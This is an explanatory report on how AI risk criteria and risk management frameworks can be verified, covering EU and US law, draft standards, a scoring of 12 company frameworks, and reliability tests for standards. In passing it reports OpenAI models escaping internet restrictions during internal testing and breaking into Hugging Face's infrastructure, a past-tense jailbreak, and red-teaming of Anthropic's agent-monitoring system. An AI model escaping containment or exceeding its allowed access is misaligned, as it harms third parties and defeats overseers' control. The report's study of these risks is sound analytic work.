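# Verifying AI risk assessment criteria and risk management strategies

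## What is being verified, and what would count as verifying it?

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the risk is low enough for the system to go into use. The company that built the system usually makes this judgement itself. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some companies to write down how they do it, and the resulting documents usually contain risk criteria and a risk management strategy. A risk criterion is a stated rule for judging how serious a risk is or whether it is acceptable. A risk management strategy is the planned tests, safeguards, decisions and monitoring meant to keep the risk within the criteria.

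Checking these documents from outside is far less settled than writing them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have nonetheless agreed with the US government to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also agreed to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

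### Risk, and the chain from law to outcome

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A ventilator controller that fails once in ten years may therefore pose far more risk than a spelling checker that errs every day.

Older safety-critical industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the limit in US aviation for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, which is no more than one per billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Rules that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk in this way are risk acceptance criteria. They are applied to the residual risk, which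 is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of skill at some dangerous task that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds serve as a proxy for risk but don't specify how probable or severe the harm would be.

A criterion is one of several steps between a law and its effects on people. EU law sets general duties for high-risk systems, such as safety components of regulated products, and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. The European standards bodies released the relevant draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, for comment in May 2026. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk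 but does not specify what level is acceptable, so each company sets its own. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists delays to the standards as one reason compliance had been more burdensome than expected.

Laws governing the most capable general-purpose models reach companies mainly through safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EU and California use these frameworks. In the EU, a developer can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice that requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though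 what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

After setting out its framework, the company carries out the assessment: it tests the system, estimates the residual risk and compares it with the criterion. Somebody then decides whether to release the system, and if people use it, harm may or may not result. Any of these steps can be sound while the next one fails, so the word "verified" is of little use unless the step is named.

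### Verification, validation, evaluation and audit

Verification and validation are terms from systems engineering, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes them with two classic questions. Verification answers "did I build the system right?" and validation answers "did I build the right system?" CEN-CENELEC's draft defines verification more formally as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system or process fulfils specified requirements. Validation concerns whether a requirement is the right one, so that meeting it does lower risk.

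A system can pass verification and fail validation by a wide margin. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios, written by doctors, to three language models and to 1,298 people in the UK. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, and all three would have met a requirement of 90% on written cases. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but testing a model without its users can still give a misleading result.

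*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and reserves verification for confirming that a specific claim is true. A model can do well in an evaluation while a claim about it is false. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface, and a good score in such a test is no evidence that a company can contain the model on its own premises. Containment failed in 2026, when OpenAI models being tested internally got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

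An audit is a structured check by an independent party that ends in a stated conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to express how much confidence that conclusion deserves, which depends on the access and time the auditor had. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible, the auditor can rule out material deception. A system can also pass an audit even if it fails an evaluation. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" to significant steps such as pausing development. Such a company could pass an audit of compliance with its own framework regardless of what it did after a bad test result.

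Each of these activities applies to more than models. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act (2025)* ties each legal requirement to a set of controls and tests, and includes organisational processes such as documentation and quality assurance among the things to examine.

### Five questions for a health-advice assistant

Suppose a company offers a health-advice assistant. People type in their symptoms, and the assistant suggests what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. The company says it will accept at most one serious harm per 10 million conversations. Its strategy is to test each new version on cases written by doctors, have the assistant send apparent emergencies to emergency services, review a sample of conversations, and withdraw the product if harms exceed the limit. The company and its numbers are invented, but OpenAI launched a real consumer health tool, ChatGPT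 Health, in January 2026.

A checker can ask five separate questions, and the answers can easily differ. A provider may test poorly and still go a year without causing harm. It may also keep every promise it made but have promised the wrong thing.

*Is the criterion clear enough to test?* Assessors can check this by reading the wording and by having two people count the same set of cases separately to see whether their totals match. For example, "one serious harm per 10 million conversations" doesn't specify whether a cancer found four months late is serious, whether a harm is the assistant's if the user ignored correct advice, or whether a week of messages is one conversation or twenty. The definition of a serious incident in CEN-CENELEC's draft, adapted from the Act, includes harm that a system leads to indirectly, such as when an assistant tells someone to wait before seeking care. Real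 frameworks tend to fail this test. None of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues scored reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached.

*Is it the right criterion?* To judge this, a checker needs evidence from outside the provider's files about how often comparable people come to harm when they ring a nurse, search the web or do nothing, and about how much risk the people exposed would accept. A limit of one in 10 million might be strict or lax by that comparison. It is also an average, so the provider could meet it while nearly all the harm fell on people with diabetes. And because it is a rate, the number of injuries it permits rises with every new user. Part of the answer is a value judgement that people cannot make by testing, although evidence can inform it.

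To verify that an assessment was done properly, a checker needs the test cases, the raw results, the grading rules, proof that the tested version is the one on sale and, ideally, the chance to rerun the tests. The choice of cases can decide the result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions. The tool handled textbook emergencies such as stroke correctly, but it under-rated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. A provider that tested only textbook cases would have missed these errors. When a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted markedly, mostly towards less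 urgent care. Tests that left out friends and relatives would not have detected this shift.

*Was the strategy followed?* The evidence lies inside the company, in its logs, release records, staff and running safeguards. Checking it means finding out, for example, whether anyone read the sampled conversations or whether a version was released after failing its tests. A documented safeguard can also malfunction in use. In the ChatGPT Health test, crisis messages appeared more often when suicidal patients described no specific method than when they described one. Published documents will not reveal such things, so Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. In the first of these, in March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's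 system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

*Did outcomes match?* To answer this, the checker needs the number of serious harms after release and the total number of conversations, so that the harms can be expressed as a rate. The harms are much harder to count. A person who dies at home after the assistant told them to wait cannot file a complaint. The provider has the chat and the hospital has the medical record, and unless someone links the two, the count may be low only because nobody looked for the harms.

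### Why a bridge or a drug is easier to check

An AI provider may change the model, the software around it and the filters on its output while keeping the same product name, and users' habits change too. By contrast, a bridge that passed its load test last year is the same today apart from wear, and a drug keeps the formula that the regulator approved. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. Approval of one version of the health assistant is therefore weak evidence about the next.

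Testers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose assistant because people can type anything into it, whereas a bridge or a drug has a defined use. Research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues found that putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get past a model's safety training. Ordinary users are as hard to anticipate as hostile ones. When Bean and colleagues read 30 users' conversations closely, they found that 16 opened with only part of the information the model needed. They also found that two people who described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice. Ziosi and colleagues think most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

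The worst harms are also hard to measure because they are rare. A trial of modest size can reveal a common side effect, but a test of a few thousand conversations will almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in 10 million. Such a harm can also take a long time to appear in real use. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports that babyl, a national service in Rwanda, used AI to help triage patients in almost 3.9 million consultations from 2019 to 2023, still well short of 10 million. Waiting for data is not an option for the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Aviation and nuclear power improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues note that an irreversible or global harm may leave no chance to do the same.

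Finally, the developer holds most of the evidence. An independent engineer can measure a bridge, but only the developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during training and how the internal tests went. It also often has stronger systems in-house than any it sells. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since it protects trade secrets and security. Outsiders cannot build their own copy to study, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. On-site access does not always solve the problem. After the break-in at Hugging Face, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked on site at OpenAI for six days, but Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

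## What risk criteria exist today, and can they be checked?

Seven documents shape most of what developers in the EU and the United States write down about acceptable risk. They are Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the draft standard prEN 18228, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and two voluntary standards, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the international bodies ISO and IEC. None of them sets the acceptable level of risk. A checker can therefore often establish whether a developer has a criterion and kept to it, but has much less basis for judging whether the criterion is good.

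### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 9* (text as of 27 July 2026) requires the provider of a high-risk system to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". That sentence doesn't specify who judges this or what level of risk is acceptable. The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, which suggests that it can't stop once risk is within the limit it has set for itself.

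Article 9 does require numbers in one place. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have fixed beforehand. If the health-advice assistant counted as high-risk, its threshold might be to under-rate the urgency of no more than 2% of emergencies in a test set. A checker could easily verify that the provider wrote down the 2% limit before the test and that the system met it. But Article 9 has no rule for getting from 2% of test emergencies to an acceptable number of injured people, and that step requires most of the judgement.

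Before the Act was passed, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticized this approach, calling the Commission's original version unworkable and backing amendments to add reasonableness and a weighing of costs against benefits. The original required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. Legislators narrowed that to the "relevant" residual risk, but the enacted sentence on acceptability mentions neither reasonableness nor costs.

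CEN-CENELEC drafted prEN 18228 to turn the duty into a procedure. Under the draft, the provider judges whether risks are acceptable. The provider's management is responsible for a policy on how to set "risk acceptability criteria", and separate clauses cover individual residual risks and the overall residual risk.

The draft requires objective criteria but leaves the level open. Two companies could sell rival triage tools, one accepting a missed emergency in every 1,000 cases and the other in every 100,000, and both sets of criteria could satisfy the draft. An auditor who objected to the laxer limit would probably have to appeal to the state of the art, which the provider must take into account. If a competitor misses a hundred times fewer emergencies, a limit of one in 1,000 is hard to defend. That argument isn't available for a new kind of product with no competitors. If the draft becomes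 a harmonised standard, a provider that follows the procedure will be presumed compliant even though it chose its own limit.

Leaving the level open makes some sense, because the same document has to cover hiring software, exam grading and border control, and no single figure would suit them all. Makers of medical devices have worked for years under ISO 14971, a standard that also requires objective criteria without setting a level. But they can also use standards for particular devices, which set limits for many hazards, such as how much current may leak into a patient. Providers of high-risk AI have few such limits.

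Criteria for acceptable risk are even harder to set for fundamental rights. The draft covers risks to these rights as well as to health and safety, and it has a separate annex on setting criteria for interferences with rights. A provider can count missed emergencies, but it is much less clear what rate of unjustified asylum refusals would be acceptable, or who would be entitled to decide.

### The most capable general-purpose models

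The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closer to a criterion that an outsider could test. In Commitment 4 of its Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise to specify acceptance criteria for systemic risks and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. Under Measure 4.1, they define tiers of model capability for each risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. Developers may use another kind of criterion where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

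The developer must then justify why staying within its tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. It must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

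The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, not the estimates of harm. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which the Code gives as examples of adequate scores. The EU's AI Office could therefore confirm that a model had crossed a tier and still have only a description in words of how dangerous that was. The Office does at least see the reasoning, because signatories must give it their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming the framework. Before they put a model on the market, they must also send the Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

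The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm but does not limit its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harms from separate incidents are not added together. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

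Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that describes how they define their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must comply with it. The state can enforce the framework, but each company sets its own thresholds and may raise them later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would harm security if published, provided they keep the full text for five years.

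Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align the Act with California's law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that large developers must implement, publish and adhere to their own frameworks. One difference from California is that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, so it could conceivably ask for more precise thresholds without new legislation.

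The two voluntary standards apply to any organisation that builds or uses AI. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST advises organisations to determine and document their own risk tolerance and expressly does not prescribe one. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard also from 2023, an organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable AI risks and assesses its systems against them. Outside certifiers can then certify the result. A certificate is evidence that this process exists and is in use, but not that the organisation chose the right criteria. Both standards can also have indirect legal effect, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how their own frameworks incorporate national and international standards.

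| Source | Who sets the acceptable level | In what terms | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider, by default | Acceptable residual risk, per hazard and overall; test thresholds fixed in advance | Authorities, in the provider's documentation | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| prEN 18228 | Provider | Objective criteria, no level specified | Whoever may inspect the provider's risk management file | Draft |
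| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Measurable capability tiers plus a safety margin | AI Office, unredacted | In use; the underlying duties are enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Framework aligned with California's law | The public | Applies from January 2027 |
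| NIST framework | Organisation | Its own documented risk tolerance | Whoever the organisation chooses | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Criteria separating acceptable from unacceptable risks | Certifiers, if it seeks a certificate | Voluntary |

### What is in force

Article 9 does not apply to anyone yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, which moved the dates, also narrowed the rules' scope. A component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to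 health and safety, so a system meant solely for convenience or efficiency is excluded, even if it is part of a regulated machine.

The duties covered by the Code of Practice have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Signing the Code doesn't give a provider the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would, and the Commission has not yet requested one for these models.

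SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Federal action threatens both it and the RAISE Act. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, so a version of that duty would survive at federal level (Law360, *Draft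 House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The draft has not become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterms, though a federal standard may follow.

### What 12 companies wrote

Developers write their own criteria under all of these regimes, so we have to read their frameworks to see what the criteria are and whether they can be checked. Twelve companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored them all. They divided good risk management into 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score from 0 to 100%, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They scored firm commitments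 higher than discretionary ones. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency.

Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
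| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

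The bottom row shows what a hypothetical company would score if it copied the best-scoring peer on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so companies could have written much stronger documents without inventing anything new. This figure calls for some caution, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the top score belonged to a company outside the five leading developers, and such a company may find it easy to make ambitious promises.

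Companies can currently achieve the least in risk analysis and evaluation, the part of risk management that includes acceptance criteria. A company could fix weak governance by copying its peers and older industries, which have had risk officers and board committees for decades. But Stelling and colleagues suspect that mature methods for risk analysis may not exist yet.

Companies scored worse on defining a risk tolerance than they did overall. Meta came first with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost every other company scored below 10%. Most companies described the harm they wanted to prevent, some of them in numbers. xAI cited more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No company gave a probability. OpenAI's framework, for example,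 left unclear whether the company would accept a one-in-100 or a one-in-a-million yearly chance of such an event. No company documented a process for setting a tolerance either, and Google DeepMind stated that its thresholds for misaligned models had no explicit acceptance criteria.

These definitions also differ from the law's. An accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

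Several frameworks make the limit depend on what other companies do. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and Anthropic reserved the option to lower its safeguards if a competitor released something equally dangerous without them. An auditor checking such a criterion would also need to know the competitor's risks. Whenever one company lowered its standard, the standard would also drop for everyone else.

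The study has serious limits, most of which it acknowledges. It scores companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little will do badly, and one that breaks its promises can do well. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. A company could also earn marks for a threshold set far too high. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also the lead author of the earlier framework that its rubric follows. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its document. Other rubrics produce different rankings. This study put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies on safety more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The finding that no company states a probability depends far less on the rubric, since any reader can confirm it from the documents.

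xAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions of their documents during the study, and both lost marks because the new versions were vaguer. DeepMind's earlier version had a threshold for models that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, while the newer one refers only to "historical rates". Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026, after the scoring had closed. That version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, though it explained why at length. Anthropic's 34% score is therefore for version 2.2, from May 2025, and is a poor guide to its present policy.

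### Paired indicators

Stelling and colleagues want companies to state their criteria as linked pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a score on a test of dangerous capability. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well a safeguard works. If the risk indicator passes a threshold X, the control indicator must reach a level Y. If the company can't reach Y, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

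For the health-advice assistant, the rule might be that if a new version under-rates more than 2% of emergencies in testing, a separate filter must catch at least 95% of those errors. With a 95% catch rate, a version that under-rates 2% of emergencies would leave one in 1,000 missed by both. At 10%, they would miss five in 1,000, so the company would need a second pair of thresholds with a stricter filter, or a limit above which it abandons that version.

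Y should follow from the risk tolerance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people a year seriously try to use a model to build a biological weapon, and that its full help adds 1 in 1,000 to each person's chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack. Without safeguards, the model adds 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02 expected attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If the company will accept one every 5,000 years, its safeguards must stop all but 1% of those people. Critics can then challenge the 1% limit by disputing the estimates behind it. If 200 people a year try, for example, the limit must be 0.1%.

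Published frameworks contain pieces of such rules. OpenAI had one quite precise risk indicator, for AI that improves itself. It would be met if a generation's worth of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasted for several months. Companies were clearer about protecting models from theft than about preventing misuse. Google DeepMind tied its security thresholds to levels published by the research organisation RAND. No company stated a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. All the companies gave little reasoning to connect their risk indicators to their controls. Google DeepMind scored highest on this, with 50%, and half of the companies scored 10% or less.

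### Making a vague threshold testable

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained a typical control threshold. For models at its third safety level, it had to be "highly unlikely" that people with realistic resources could "consistently" extract information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. The aim is sensible, but two honest testers could disagree about whether the same model passed. The following rewrite replaces one loose phrase at a time, using invented numbers.

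1. *Realistic resources.* Specify the attacker: a biology graduate with a paid account, no inside access and one week to try.
2. *Greatly increases, compared with other tools.* Have specialists write 50 secret questions about the hardest steps in making a weapon. Give the questions to a comparison group who have only a search engine, and keep those that fewer than 5% of the group can answer.
3. *Consistently.* Count an attacker as successful if, within the week, the model gives correct answers to at least a fifth of the remaining questions. It matters that the unit is a person and not a prompt. If each attempt at a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.
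4. *Highly unlikely.* Set the limit at 1% of attackers, and require 95% confidence that the true rate is below it.
5. Add what the original sentence leaves out, which is when the test happens and what follows from failure. The company tests every version before release, and again after any change to the safeguards. A version that fails stays unreleased.

The result is a criterion that an auditor could apply: *before each release, tests must show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of biology graduates, given a paid account and one week, can get correct answers from the model to a fifth of a secret set of questions that search engines rarely help with.*

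The fourth step requires a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attackers succeed, a company needs 299 attackers to fail in a row, which would take almost six years at a week each. A limit of 5% would take 59 attackers and a little over one year. When the criterion is vague, readers can't tell how much testing it requires or whether anyone has done it. The rewrite makes the criterion possible to verify, but it still needs validation, because the rewrite doesn't show that a fifth is the right share or that the questions track real danger.

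### Should the criteria be numerical?

Numbers like these could be criticized as falsely precise, and someone who sees "one in 5,000 years" in a framework may trust it more than it deserves. Decades of flight and accident data support civil aviation's numerical limit, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted bioterrorism. In the example above, underestimating the number of attackers tenfold, which would not be surprising, makes the safeguards ten times too weak.

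A common argument for stating a risk tolerance is that a company accepts some level of risk when it releases a model, whether or not it names one. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a stated tolerance, the choice of safeguards sets it implicitly, where outsiders can't examine it. This seems to me a good reason to write down a tolerance, but not to claim a precise estimate of the risk. A company can state its tolerance exactly, since it chooses that, and still give its uncertain estimate of the risk as a range. The Code of Practice already allows estimates expressed as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

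A second worry is that companies will game the criteria. A company whose release depends on a score has reasons to train towards the test or to pick a test that its model will pass. It can also change its thresholds. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Secret questions and outside testers make it harder to game the tests. Publishing specific thresholds gives some protection against later changes, since observers could see that xAI had removed something only because the draft had been specific. California's 30-day rule and the Code's changelog requirement also help, though neither forbids such changes.

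A company can set a precise risk threshold and still revise it every year, if it gives its reasons. Some critics of fixed commitments argue that rigid thresholds can distort a risk assessment, because the company ends up arguing about whether it has crossed an old line instead of asking what is dangerous now. A threshold from 2024 may well measure the wrong thing by 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has added that a static threshold could put a cautious company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. Both points have some force, but they are stronger objections to permanent thresholds than to numerical ones. Rewording the thresholds won't solve the competitive problem, because it comes from each company setting its own limit.

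The case for numerical criteria is weakest for the probability of a catastrophe. It is much stronger for safeguards, which a company can test as often as its budget allows, and it is also strong for ordinary high-risk systems, whose errors are frequent enough to count. A provider of hiring software may not be able to say how much discrimination is acceptable, and perhaps nobody should try to. But it can commit in advance to a maximum gap between the rates at which its system rejects qualified men and women, and an auditor with the applicants' records could check whether it kept to that limit.

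## How can a proposed standard or framework be tested before it is adopted?

Mistakes in a standard become expensive to correct once companies have built their processes around it. Researchers test a new questionnaire or laboratory instrument before relying on it, and they could test a draft risk standard the same way, since people also use it to turn evidence into a verdict. An instrument is reliable if different people who apply it to the same thing get the same result, and valid if the result reflects what they set out to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low is reliable but not valid.

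The table lists six tests that researchers could run on a draft, using the health-advice assistant as the example.

| Test | How to run it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | List the known ways such assistants hurt people and look for a clause that addresses each | Whether the clauses work |
| Agreement | Give several assessors the same file and keep them apart | Whether they all make the same mistake |
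| Discrimination | Have assessors apply the draft to sound versions and to versions with planted faults, without knowing which is which | Whether it catches faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Past failures | Give assessors the files that existed before known failures, mixed with files on products that did no harm | Whether the next failure will resemble the last |
| Feasibility | Have large and small companies follow the draft and record the time and cost | Whether the effort makes anyone safer |
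| Traceability | Match each legal duty to a clause, and each clause to a duty | Whether the law requires the right things |

A test of a draft standard on past failures also needs to include harmless products, because assessors who know that a product injured people will find warning signs in its file. If they flag nine in ten of the failures but also nine in ten of the harmless products, the draft has not helped them tell the two apart.

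### Do two assessors reach the same answer?

Suppose two assessors separately sort 100 AI systems. Both call 25 of them high-risk. Each calls another 15 high-risk that the other one clears, and both clear the remaining 45. They agree on 70 systems, which sounds respectable, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Each assessor calls 40% of the systems high-risk. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "high-risk" for 16% of systems (0.4 × 0.4) and both would have cleared 36% (0.6 × 0.6), for a total of 52%. Cohen's kappa expresses how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

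κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One widely used scale labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", but a regulator should probably judge such values more strictly. Of the 40 systems that each assessor here calls high-risk, the other agrees on only 25. For 30 of the 100 systems, the provider's legal duties depend on which assessor reviews the system. Only 25 systems would count as high-risk if every provider could pick the more lenient assessor for its system, compared with 55 if the regulator acted whenever either assessor rated a system high-risk.

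Raw agreement overstates a rule's reliability even more when few systems are high-risk. If both assessors flag the same two systems out of 100, each flags four more alone, and both clear the other 90, they agree on 92% of the systems, but their kappa is only 0.29.

*Tough Decisions?* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people agreed when classifying AI systems under a draft of the AI Act. Sixteen people, seven with a legal background, sorted eight short case descriptions into the Act's four risk classes. Four cases were obvious and covered by the draft, such as a spam filter. The other four came from published discussions of hard cases, such as a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism. The participants classified half of the cases from their own reading of the draft and half with a guide of 20 questions, built much like a decision tree.

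The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is 0.8 for reliable data and about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Without the guide, alpha was 0.32 on the obvious cases and 0.23 on the hard ones. With the guide, it rose to 0.44 on the obvious cases but fell to 0.09 on the hard ones. Accuracy on the obvious cases rose from 65.6% to 71.9%, but that is two more correct answers out of 32 and could easily be due to chance.

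Without the guide, people with a legal background agreed much more than the others on obvious cases (0.51 against 0.27), but hardly more on hard cases (0.20 against 0.16). Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from the draft's wording, and not only from a lack of training. The study was very small, though, and legislators have since changed the text. Participants also spent only about a minute and a half on each case, whereas a company with money at stake would take far longer and ask for advice.

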